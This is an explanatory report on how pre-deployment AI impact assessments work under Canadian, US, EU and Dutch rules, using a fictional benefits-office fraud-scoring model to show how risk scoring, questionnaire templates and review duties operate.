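# Pre-deployment impact assessments for AI systems: how the templates work, what evidence they produce and where people still review it

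## What an AI impact assessment is and who has to make one

An AI impact assessment is a structured record that an organisation makes before it puts an AI system to use. The record covers what the system is for, whom it is likely to affect and how, and what the organisation will do to prevent or limit harm. Most organisations use a template, a fixed set of questions on paper or in software, and most answer the questions themselves. Canada's federal government adopted a binding requirement for these assessments in 2019. The United States government and the European Union now have their own rules, which differ on who must make an assessment and what happens to those who do not.

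In a fictional example, a benefits office pays housing support and receives 50,000 applications a year. Its investigators can look closely at about 2,000 of them. The office plans to buy a model that scores every new application for suspected fraud, which a software company has trained on the office's past investigations. The 2,000 applications with the highest scores will go to an investigator, and payment will wait until the investigator has finished. Under EU law, the software company is the provider because it develops the system and puts it on the market, and the office is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work.

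The office writes its assessment before the model has been used on any applicant. Auditors of a running system can check whom the model flagged, how many flags proved right, and how long honest applicants waited for their money. The office has to forecast all of this from test data and its knowledge of its own procedures, so its assessment is about as good as those forecasts.

Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the software company, as provider, must carry out a conformity assessment before it sells a high-risk product, to show that the product meets legal requirements such as those on data quality, documentation and accuracy. The company can do that without knowing that this office withholds rent money during an investigation, or how many applicants have savings to live on in the meantime. A benchmark test is narrower still. Developers run a model on a fixed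 set of tasks and count the correct answers, and the score describes the model regardless of how anyone later uses it. Benchmark results can go into an impact assessment as evidence, but they cannot replace it, because using a model that ranks old cases very well may still put families into arrears.

### Where the idea came from

Impact assessments come from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement of environmental effects and alternatives before they go ahead with a major project. It does not require them to choose the cleanest alternative. The Supreme Court held in 1989, in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, that the act forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. AI assessments face the same limit, and some of the rules below cover only organisations that skip the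 assessment, not those whose assessment turns out badly.

Privacy officials in several countries took up the method in the 1990s, and the US Congress required federal agencies to do privacy impact assessments in the E-Government Act of 2002. AI impact assessments also draw on human rights practice. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an ethics advice note for EU-funded researchers, starts from the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should look for ways their activities may harm people's rights.

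In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, then based at New York University, proposed "algorithmic impact assessments" for public agencies. An agency would assess its own system. It would also involve outsiders by giving researchers access to examine the system, notifying the public before acquiring it, taking comments, and offering people a way to challenge an inadequate assessment.

By then, Canadian officials were already drafting the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. According to the Government of Canada's timeline, *Progress on AI in government*, drafting ran from October 2017 to March 2019, and the directive launched on 4 March 2019 and applied to all new automated decision systems from 1 April 2020. Its questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), shares its name with the New York proposal but relies mainly on the self-assessment part. A department answers the questions,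 software computes a score, and outside experts are involved only if the system scores above the lowest level. In 2021, the Dutch government introduced the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which researchers at Utrecht University wrote as a guide for discussion among officials, without a score.

### Canada: assess and publish before launch

Under the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) and release the final results before a system goes live. It must then review the AIA on a schedule, and again whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* currently has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it.

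The directive covers systems that make or support an administrative decision, which the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines as any decision that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. The word "support" matters for the benefits office because its model doesn't make decisions on its own. The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* gives as examples deciding who is eligible for benefits and launching an investigation into a person's conduct. A federal office with this model would have a hard time arguing that the directive doesn't apply.

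Officials amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada says the aims were to increase transparency, strengthen accountability at senior level, and improve testing and monitoring. The AIA now has more detailed questions and more room to explain impacts and mitigation measures. *Text changes to the Directive*, the government's November 2024 draft of the amendment, assigns responsibility for the assessment to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or to another senior official appointed by the head of the department.

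The directive is government policy, not a statute. A department that ignores it answers to the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, which can take measures under the Financial Administration Act. There is no schedule of fines. Publication probably puts more pressure on departments, since anyone can look for a required AIA and ask where it is.

### United States: assess or switch off

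US federal agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. It replaced a memorandum of the previous administration and applies its strictest rules to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must complete a written impact assessment before it deploys such a system. The assessment includes the system's purpose, data and likely effects, an independent reviewer's comments, and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document this and the other minimum practices for their high-impact systems. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and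 the intelligence agencies need not follow the minimum practices.

Vought also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including the detection of fraudulent use or attempted use of government services. If the benefits office were a federal agency, an official could try to rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the score is not a principal basis for opening an investigation. Pointing out that an investigator makes the final decision would not be enough, because a system can be high-impact even with human oversight.

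An agency must safely discontinue a high-impact use of AI if the use does not meet the minimum practices or the agency cannot properly mitigate the risk. Unlike in environmental law, a bad result therefore itself has consequences. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer may also waive a given requirement for a system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and, as far as law and policy allow, publish a summary with reasons. Enforcement stays inside the executive branch, and the memorandum gives members of the public no rights that they could take to court.

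### European Union: one duty in force, one postponed

The older European duty, in Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. It requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) from any organisation, public or private, whose planned use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must complete the DPIA before the processing starts. A DPIA is always required for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. If the controller cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection authority, which can forbid the processing. Failure to make a DPIA can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although each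 member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the duty after leaving the EU.

Article 27 of the AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which covers matters beyond personal data, such as discrimination, children's rights and access to a fair hearing. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu (*Article 27*), only some deployers of the high-risk systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, must carry one out. These deployers are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that ranks job applicants with AI also uses a high-risk system but does not have to carry out an FRIA. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate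 eligibility for benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. It is arguable whether this includes a fraud flag raised before any such decision, and the benefits office would have to settle that early.

A deployer must complete the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first using the system and update it when the facts change. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment the provider has already made. It must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products, of the results. Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not require the deployer to wait for approval, even if the findings are worrying. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents from the authority, and deployers that are public bodies must enter a summary of their findings in an EU database.

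The penalties for skipping a FRIA are uncertain. The AI Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for a list of breaches, which covers other duties of deployers but not Article 27. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, added an item to the list, but not Article 27. Member states must therefore set the penalties themselves under a general clause, which requires measures that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but allows warnings alone. They also decide how far they will fine their own public authorities.

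None of this is binding yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems of Annex III, the only ones for which anyone must complete a FRIA, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products. The legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were late.

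Under the amendment, a system in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, but public authorities must in any case bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030. On a plain reading, the benefits office could start its model in November 2027, leave the design alone and have until August 2030 to produce a FRIA, whereas an office that introduces a newly built model in January 2028 must produce one first. According to a recital, the grace period also covers further units of a type already on the market, so the later office might also be able to delay its assessment if its supplier had sold the same model before the cutoff. This gives offices a reason to start using a system before assessing it, which is strange for a rule about assessment before use. The GDPR has no such grace period, so the office needs a DPIA whenever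 it starts.

### The official template is still a draft

Article 27(5) requires the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for the Act, to develop a questionnaire template for the FRIA, "including through an automated tool". As of early December 2026, neither the template nor the tool is final. According to the Commission's announcement of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office has drafted the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, together with an explanatory notice on who must assess and when. Anyone may comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers had until 4 December to volunteer to try the draft on one of their own systems. The automated tool, an online version of the form on the Commission's information platform for the Act, will follow once the template is adopted.

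The final template will matter more than the word "facilitate" in Article 27(5) suggests, because its fields will in practice limit what a regulator sees. The European Commission confirms that deployers will have to use the template, and they must submit the completed form with their notification.

The amendment also changed how the FRIA relates to the DPIA. The original paragraph 4 stated only that the FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already met some of the same obligations, so deployers had to guess how the two documents fit together. Deployers may now refer to the relevant parts of the DPIA or copy them in, and the template must allow for both. (The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu runs the old and new wording together, so readers should take care with it.) Reusing the DPIA will save work, but it could also carry gaps into the FRIA. A DPIA for the fraud model would cover data sources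 and security thoroughly but might have very little on how six weeks without rent money affects a family.

Organisations that want to start now can use unofficial guides. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, from the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, a national human rights body, divides the work into five phases and addresses public authorities in particular. *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines the data protection and fundamental rights assessments in 64 pages. It begins with a description of the project and then covers whether each assessment is necessary, which is a sensible order because organisations need to describe a system before they can classify it.

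### The steps for the benefits office

No single law prescribes all of the following steps, and real offices go back and forth between them. Put together from the various rules and guides, the assessment of the fraud model would go roughly like this:

1. The office describes the planned use: what the model scores, which data it draws on and what an investigator does with a flag. From this it works out which rules apply and what level of risk the system carries.
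2. Staff fill in the questionnaire on purpose, expected benefit, affected groups and possible harms. They may have a language model draft some answers, which a person then has to check.
3. The office and the software company test the model on past cases, and perhaps in a small pilot, to learn how often it flags honest applicants and whether such errors fall more heavily on some groups.
4. The office consults applicants, tenants' organisations and its own investigators about what a flag would mean for them. Their answers may send staff back to the questionnaire.
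5. The office chooses mitigation measures, such as paying rent while an investigation runs, and plans human oversight: who may overrule the score, on what information and with how much time for each case.
6. Someone who neither built the model nor wrote the assessment carries out an independent review of the record and the test results.
7. A senior official approves the system, sends it back or refuses it. Where the rules permit, the official may instead record a waiver for a safeguard that the system does not meet.
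8. The office publishes the assessment or files it with a regulator, as the applicable law requires, and reopens it when the model, the data or the use changes.

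## Screening and scoring: how a system is given a risk level

Once the benefits office has described its planned use, it has to find out how much scrutiny its model will get. The EU and the United States define a legal category, and any system inside it gets the full set of duties. In Canada's federal government, a department answers a questionnaire, software adds up the points, and the duties increase with the total score. Both methods require human judgement, but outsiders have a harder time seeing which judgement mattered in a score, because it depends on dozens of small choices on a form, whereas disputes over a category concern a few words in a definition and are often argued in writing.

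### Legal categories in the EU and the United States

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. A system meant for a listed use is high-risk unless it fits one of four exceptions in Article 6(3). These cover systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The system must also pose no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exceptions never apply to systems that profile people. The provider classifies the system, so the software company would be the first to decide whether the fraud model is high-risk.

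According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal commentary on the European Commission's guidelines, providers should interpret the exceptions narrowly and cannot make a system low-risk by requiring human involvement alone. The kind of human involvement may still help show that a system does only procedural or preparatory work. The software company so gains little by pointing to the office's investigators, and the exceptions would not help the company anyway because the model profiles applicants. Its better argument is that a fraud flag raised before any decision on benefits falls outside Annex III.

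The US test is whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum sets no numerical threshold for "principal", and the answer depends heavily on which decision an official considers. In the benefits office, the score alone determines which applications go to an investigator, and those applicants go without rent money in the meantime. The score is therefore practically the only basis for the decision to hold back payment. If the office later refuses the application, it does so because of what the investigator found, and an official could argue that the score only prompted the investigation.

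An official who wants fewer duties will naturally talk about the refusal. The memorandum's presumption that fraud detection is high-impact is useful here, because the chief AI officer receives the written rebuttal and can ask about the six weeks before the refusal. For uses that the memorandum does not presume to be high-impact, the agency applies the definition with no presumption to rebut.

US agencies have also had a federal questionnaire meant to help them "begin to assess risk" from automated decision systems, according to *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study of several templates. The questions cover rights, health, the environment and the economy. Under the memorandum, however, whether the strict rules apply depends on the definition.

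When duties depend on a system's category, a fraud model for 50,000 households and one for a small grant programme get the same duties if both fall inside the category, and a system just outside it gets none of them. But an agency can't avoid those duties by doing well on something unrelated, such as data security, which is sometimes possible under a points system.

### How the Canadian score works

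Canada also begins with a legal category, the administrative decision. The category is broad and, according to the Government of Canada's guide on the directive's scope, includes decisions about federal employees and people outside Canada. The department scores a system with the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) only after establishing that it falls into this category.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to complete the AIA twice, at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. The first result shows the team which duties to plan for. The second should reflect the system as built, and the department publishes it as final. Many questions therefore have two wordings, "will you" for the design phase and "have you" for implementation.

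Points come from eight areas. Six measure risk and together make up the raw impact score, and the other two make up the mitigation score. The table gives the maximums from the Secretariat's October 2025 page next to those that applied before the June 2025 revision.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Maximum before June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 27 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 0 |
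| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 42 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 44 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **126** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 65 | 44 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **75** | **46** |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions, some of which are factual. The benefits office would tick "social assistance" as the type of decision and "partial automation" as the role of the system, and confirm that the model uses personal information and finds patterns in data. It would also state the data's security classification, who collected the data, and whether the supplier keeps the algorithm secret.

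The impact questions are harder. The team has to rate the decision's effects on people's rights and freedoms; their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; their health; and their economic interests. For each, it chooses "little to no impact", "moderate impact", "high impact" or "very high impact" and explains its choice. Similar scales cover effects on ecosystems and harm to people the system wrongly includes or overlooks. In two more questions, the team states whether the effects are reversible and how long they could last, from "brief" to "perpetual".

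The wording does not define the four steps, so two officials could honestly rate the same case differently. Suppose a family goes six weeks without housing support and then receives everything it was owed. One official might call the economic impact moderate because the money eventually came, while another might call it very high because some families will have lost their home by then.

Most mitigation questions are yes-or-no questions about procedure. They cover, for example, whether the audit trail records every recommendation, whether staff log each time they override the system, whether clients can challenge a decision, and whether the team consulted the clients the system will affect most.

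The software then applies one rule. If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw score. If it is 80% or more, the software takes 15% off the raw score. With a maximum of 75, the threshold is 60 points. In symbols, with *R* for the raw score and *M* for the mitigation score:

- if *M* < 60, current score = *R*
- if *M* ≥ 60, current score = 0.85 × *R*

The current score as a percentage of 169 determines the risk level. Level I is 25% or less, Level II is 26% to 50%, Level III is 51% to 75%, and Level IV is 76% or more.

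### The benefits model, one point apart

If the office's answers add up to a raw score of 90, which is 53% of 169, the model belongs in Level III ("high impact") on risk alone.

The office has also earned 59 mitigation points, or 79% of the maximum. That is below the threshold, so the current score stays at 90 and the model stays in Level III. Then someone on the team notices that the office could publish its procedure for testing data for bias, and changes a "no" to a "yes". If that answer carries a point, the mitigation total reaches 60 and the current score falls by 13.5 points to 76.5, or 45%. This moves the model to Level II, "moderate impact", although neither the model nor the number of applicants waiting for their money has changed.

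The first 59 mitigation points had no effect on the score, and points 61 to 75 would have none either. The 60th point can move any system with a raw score between 87 and 99 from Level III to Level II, and one with a raw score between 129 and 149 from Level IV to Level III. The threshold shifts whenever the Secretariat adds or reweights mitigation questions. If the maximum were 77, for instance, 80% would be 61.6 and the office would need 62 points.

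The reduction also doesn't depend on whether the mitigations address the particular harm. The office could earn 60 points largely from audit trails, privacy design and change logs. Paying rent while an investigation runs would probably help applicants more than all of these, but no mitigation question covers it directly. The office could describe it in a free-text box, or cite it as a reason to rate the economic impact lower.

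Measures that a team reports in the questionnaire count in setting a project's level, through the 15% rule. The statement on the Secretariat's page that implementing the measures does not alter the level seems to contradict this, but it refers to the duties that the directive attaches to each level. Carrying out those duties does not lower the level afterwards, and only a new AIA with updated information can change it.

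### What changes with the level

Appendix C of the directive sets the duties for each level. The table is based on the November 2024 draft of the current version, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), so details may differ from the text in force.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Public explanation of how the system works | Also an individual explanation of any refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
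| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Outside experts | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Decision | System may decide without direct human involvement | As Level I | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Staff training | How to use and explain the system, at a high level | As Level I | Also technical aspects, repeated regularly | As Level III |
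| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

Some duties apply at every risk level. Every department has to consult its lawyers before developing a system, test and monitor outcomes, and tell people how they can challenge a decision. The draft also raises the minimum requirements. Under the 2023 version of Appendix C from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, a Level I system needed no public notice, staff training or specific approval, but the draft requires all three.

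With the sixtieth mitigation point, the benefits office would still need an outside expert, an analysis of effects on different groups and an individual explanation for each refusal. But an assistant deputy minister could approve the model instead of the head of the department, staff would need less training, and the directive would no longer require a person to make the final decision. The last change matters most, because one answer about paperwork would turn the human decision from a legal requirement into a management choice. The office may well keep its investigators anyway, and it would have to redo the AIA if it later automated refusals.

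Officials also had trouble working out what counted as meeting the duties. In remarks to Canadian parliamentarians recorded on openparliament.ca, Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, said its requirements vary because systems operate in different contexts and can cause different kinds of harm. She said departments then looked for the standard they had to meet, but "unfortunately, that wasn't developed". An office can learn from its system's risk level that it needs recurring training, but not how good the training has to be.

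### Why the Treasury Board uses a score

The tool was created partly in response to public mistrust. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the paper that proposed it, cites a May 2018 poll in which only 30% of Canadians found it acceptable to use algorithms to decide who gets government support such as employment insurance, and 28% found it acceptable for immigration policy. The paper argues that even the most advanced technology fails to deliver its value without trust.

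In *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024), Dawn Hall, an adviser at the Secretariat, later explained that the scoring is a way to match the strictness of the requirements to the level of risk. The directive covers any technology that assists or replaces human judgement, from simple rules to neural networks. If every one of these systems needed Treasury Board approval, officials would either be overwhelmed by submissions or stop reading them. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, likewise describes the AIA as a risk-based way of finding the right safeguards for each use.

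Scoring also ensures that two departments that give the same answers get the same level, without needing legal advice on what "principal basis" means. Outsiders can check the arithmetic because the code is public. The documentation for the Government of Canada's *aia-eia-js*, the web version of the questionnaire, explains that some answers carry weights. But departments can read the weights too, and can fill in the form again to see which answer would lower the level.

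According to Kaye, the Secretariat's team decides how many points each question carries by judging its significance relative to the other questions. Using personal data, for example, adds points. This is a reasonable way to start, but Kaye mentions no check of the points against harms that systems later caused, and there may not have been enough systems for one. The score therefore ranks systems by what officials think is risky, and a score of 53% is not a probability or a measured amount of harm.

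### What gets lost in the addition

The software adds the scores from all areas together, so low scores in some areas can hide a severe harm in another. A system with the worst possible answer to all 20 impact questions would get the impact area's maximum of 52 points. With no points anywhere else, it would score 31%, which is Level II. Adding the full 8 points for the type of decision would raise the score to 36%, which is still Level II.

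Such a system is unlikely to exist, because a system that can ruin people's lives nearly always uses personal data, which adds points. But the calculation shows how far a system's score can depart from the level definitions. The Government of Canada's draft describes Level IV decisions as likely to have very high, irreversible and perpetual impacts on some or all of several areas, including people's rights, health and economic interests. Yet no single answer on the form, however serious, puts a system at that level. A safer design would set a minimum of Level III for any system whose harm the team itself rates "very high" and "irreversible", whatever its total score.

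Data can add up to 55 points, slightly more than impact. This makes some sense for privacy and accuracy, but it also lets an office lower its score by tidying up its data sources without changing what happens to the people it flags. The weights are also the same for every programme, so a "moderate" economic impact adds as many points for companies applying for export permits as for tenants with no savings.

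The risk level depends on the answers a department gives about its own system. The Secretariat may ask for documentary evidence, and outside reviewers use the Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* to consider whether discrepancies in the answers would indicate a different level. But the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires review only at Level II or above, so the department's own answers determine whether an outside review is required.

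The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine learning model used in employment insurance work gives a raw score of 30 and a rating of Level I, so the system needed no peer review and no analysis of effects on different groups. The score is 24% of the 126-point scale used before the 2025 revision, and three more points would have made it a Level II system. With so small a margin, someone outside the department should have checked the assessment, even though the answers may all have been correct and the model sorts workload rather than refusing claims.

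### Unknown answers

If departments do not know the answer to a question in the tool, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs them to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, where an office that does not know whether its audit trail records overrides gets no credit for recording them, but not for the risk questions, where the lowest-scoring option assumes the least risk.

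Suppose the benefits office has never followed up on applicants whose payments it held back, so it does not know how long the effects last. Under the rule, it would choose the mildest answer, that impacts are "most likely to be brief". A more careful office that interviewed fifty former applicants and found some still in debt two years later would have to answer that impacts "can last years", and could end up with a higher level and more duties than the first office.

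The 2025 wording softens this in places. A team can answer "unsure" to questions about whether the training data are representative or biased, and "unknown" to the question about what proportion of clients the system will cover, but it must explain why. A reader can then see that the team did not know. The ratings of harm to rights, health and income have no such option. If a team follows the instruction there, the published form shows "little to no impact", and a reader cannot tell whether the team found little impact or did not know, unless the team says so in the text box.

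The rule makes some sense at the design stage, when a team knows little and assuming the worst on every question could put many harmless projects in the top levels. The team will also fill in the form again before launch. But the rule applies to that second assessment too, and by then not knowing how a decision affects people is itself a risk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's previous version of the tool had the same rule, but it also stated that each question "must be answered", where the current page uses the weaker "should be". A simple fix would be to let teams answer "unknown" to any question and, at the second assessment, give that answer the same points as the worst one, so that teams have a reason to find out.

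### Revisions since 2019 and what critics still find missing

An early version, Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had around 57 questions. Officials have revised the tool repeatedly since, partly in response to their own criticism. Bitar and colleagues found that the directive did not properly consider whether there was a good reason to automate. According to the Government of Canada, the AIA gained questions in April 2023 on the reasons for automation and on effects on people with disabilities. The benefits office now has to state whether it considered doing the job without automation and what would happen if it did not deploy the model.

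Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* records 20 submissions from outside organisations during consultations on the same review. The submissions were generally supportive but asked for more user-friendly questions and, in later reviews, for better assessments and attention to human rights. The 2025 version includes a question about which human rights frameworks the team assessed.

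Some older criticism is out of date as a result. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) objected to subjective yes-or-no questions with no room to elaborate, such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?", and to questions that covered only the general type of training data. The 2025 version drops the question about stakes, provides a space for reasons with each impact rating, and includes questions about bias and representativeness. But teams must still answer yes or no to another question the paper criticised, whether the algorithm "will be difficult to interpret or to explain", with no space to say for whom.

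Longer explanations make an assessment more informative but do not change its score. A team that writes three thoughtful pages under "moderate impact" gets the same points as one that writes a sentence. The software assigns the level without using the explanations, so they matter only if somebody reads them.

The 2025 revision also shifted the weights toward questions about the system and the algorithm, which now provide 19% of the possible risk points, up from 5%. The official summary does not make this shift obvious. The impact area's maximum rose by 10 points, but its share fell slightly, from 33% to 31%. The score therefore depends more on how a system is built and who built it, and no more than before on what it does to people. This may be deliberate, since officials can check who developed a model more easily than they can predict arrears. Consultation now provides 10 of the 75 mitigation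 points, up from 2 of 46, so an office that consults nobody has to earn 60 of the remaining 65 points to get the reduction.

Newer research points to harms that fit poorly into any of the assessment's categories. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the AIA for Canada's visa triage system, which sorts applications for temporary visas, with Reddit discussions among applicants. It finds that waiting and uncertainty harmed applicants in ways the assessment did not adequately capture, and that the consequences depended on an applicant's nationality and position in the world. The comparison is convincing evidence that the assessment misses a kind of harm, although the people posting are not a random sample of applicants and their posts cannot show how much of the delay the triage system caused.

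It applies almost directly to the benefits office. The form asks how long impacts "from the decision" could last. If a team takes "the decision" to mean the final refusal, it can leave out the weeks of waiting, which are the main harm to an honest applicant. The team would have to include them if it counted the launch of an investigation as the decision, as the government's guide on scope allows. The Canadian office therefore faces the same question as its American counterpart does with "principal basis", but here the answer is hidden in a points total.

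The two approaches can be combined. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration*, a proposal for legislators, lists systems that always need an assessment in one annex and systems that do not in another, and includes a screening procedure. Canada could do something similar by setting a minimum level for certain uses, such as withholding a benefit on suspicion of fraud, and letting the score raise the level but never lower it. The measure that earns the office its sixtieth mitigation point would still be useful, but it would no longer remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision.

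## Written questionnaires and the evidence they yield

In Canada, software sets the risk level without using the written explanations. The EU rules, the US federal rules and the Dutch FRAIA don't produce a score, so the written answers are the assessment. A senior official who has to approve the fraud model gets perhaps forty pages of answers and must decide how much to believe. The official could check some of them the same afternoon, but nobody can check the rest until the model is in use and families have already lost money they need for rent.

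### What the templates cover

Article 27(1) of the AI Act, as printed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists six elements of a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, and how long and how often it will use it. It identifies the groups of people the use is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of information the provider must supply. It also describes its human oversight and what it will do if a risk materialises, including its complaints procedure.

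The AI Act's list does not mention probabilities, but the Act elsewhere defines "risk" as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. An office that only names harms has therefore arguably left the risk part of its assessment unfinished. There is no settled way to estimate either probability or severity for a right such as dignity. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) calls the design of models for this the "elephant in the room" of the Act.

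The US list for high-impact AI is longer. OMB requires agencies to cover the purpose, data, likely effects, independent review and signed acceptance of risk. They must also cover the expected benefit, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis, as well as the capability of the model, the costs and a schedule for reassessment. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, agencies must complete assessments before and throughout deployment.

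The FRAIA has four parts, which a team of lawyers, technical staff and managers discusses together. The parts cover why the organisation wants an algorithm, which data and what kind of algorithm it will use, how staff will use the output, and how the algorithm would affect fundamental rights. In the rights part, the team identifies the rights at stake and judges how seriously the algorithm would infringe them. It then considers whether the algorithm would achieve its aim, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the aim justifies the infringement. In *FRAIA in action*, a report on 15 pilots in Dutch public bodies, Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024) warn that a team can't draw conclusions from the rights part alone.

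Companies write their own templates. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) describes a large audio-streaming platform's template, which has more than two dozen questions for the teams that build the platform's recommendation and subscription systems.

| Topic | EU: FRIA | US: M-25-21 | Netherlands: FRAIA | Streaming company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and use | Process, period and frequency of use | Purpose and expected benefit | Reasons, goals, public values, legal basis | Function and intended use |
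| Data and model | Only as far as the provider's information bears on risk | Quality of data, capability of model | Data sources, type of algorithm | Training data, links to other systems |
| People and harm | Groups affected, specific risks to each | Potential impacts | Rights at stake, seriousness of the infringement | Worst cases, unequal outcomes for creators and listeners |
| Measures | Human oversight, response to harm, complaints | Schedule for reassessment | Role of staff, less intrusive alternatives | Changes already made or still possible |
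| Weighing up | None | Costs, independent review, signed acceptance of risk | Whether the aim justifies the infringement | Where outside advice or auditing would help |

The benefits office could complete every element of Article 27(1) without stating how much fraud the model catches. If it found a serious harm, it would have nothing in the FRIA to weigh the harm against. The US and Dutch templates both cover the model's benefit, and the Dutch one, the FRAIA, also includes a question about whether the office needs an algorithm at all.

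### Four kinds of answer

The answers in a completed questionnaire are descriptions of the system, predictions of harm, promises to reduce it, or references to measurements. How much an official can rely on an answer depends on its type.

The statement "Investigators receive the 2,000 applications with the highest scores" is a description, which an outsider can check before launch against the contract, the code and the staff instructions. A true description shows what the office is about to do, but not whether that is wise. An office may not fully understand a system it has bought. OMB encourages US agencies to document a purchased system's known capabilities and limitations and the origin of its training data. In the Dutch pilots, Straatman and colleagues found that external developers were valuable for the technical questions, although several developers said the work took a lot of time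 and they would have to charge the client for it.

"Few honest applicants will fall behind on their rent" is a prediction. When the official signs, a reviewer can examine the reasons behind it but cannot yet check whether it came true. A reviewer can check this later only if the office worded the prediction precisely enough.

The promise "Investigators will close every case within 15 working days" is evidence of an intention, and it is better evidence if the office has set aside the means to keep it. If one investigator can close 100 cases a year, 2,000 flags need 20 investigators, and an office with 12 could not keep the promise. Templates don't always require that much detail. A student quoted in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* complained that many of the Canadian mitigation questions did not specify what a procedure should consist of.

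An answer such as "In a test on last year's applications, 600 of the 2,000 with the highest scores were fraudulent" refers to a measurement. The evidence is in the test report, so the form should state who ran the test, when, on which data and on which version of the model. The streaming company's template includes a question on whether the team has measured unequal outcomes, and a team that has not must describe the tests it needs and when it plans to run them. This is sensible, but a hurried reader could mistake planned tests for completed ones.

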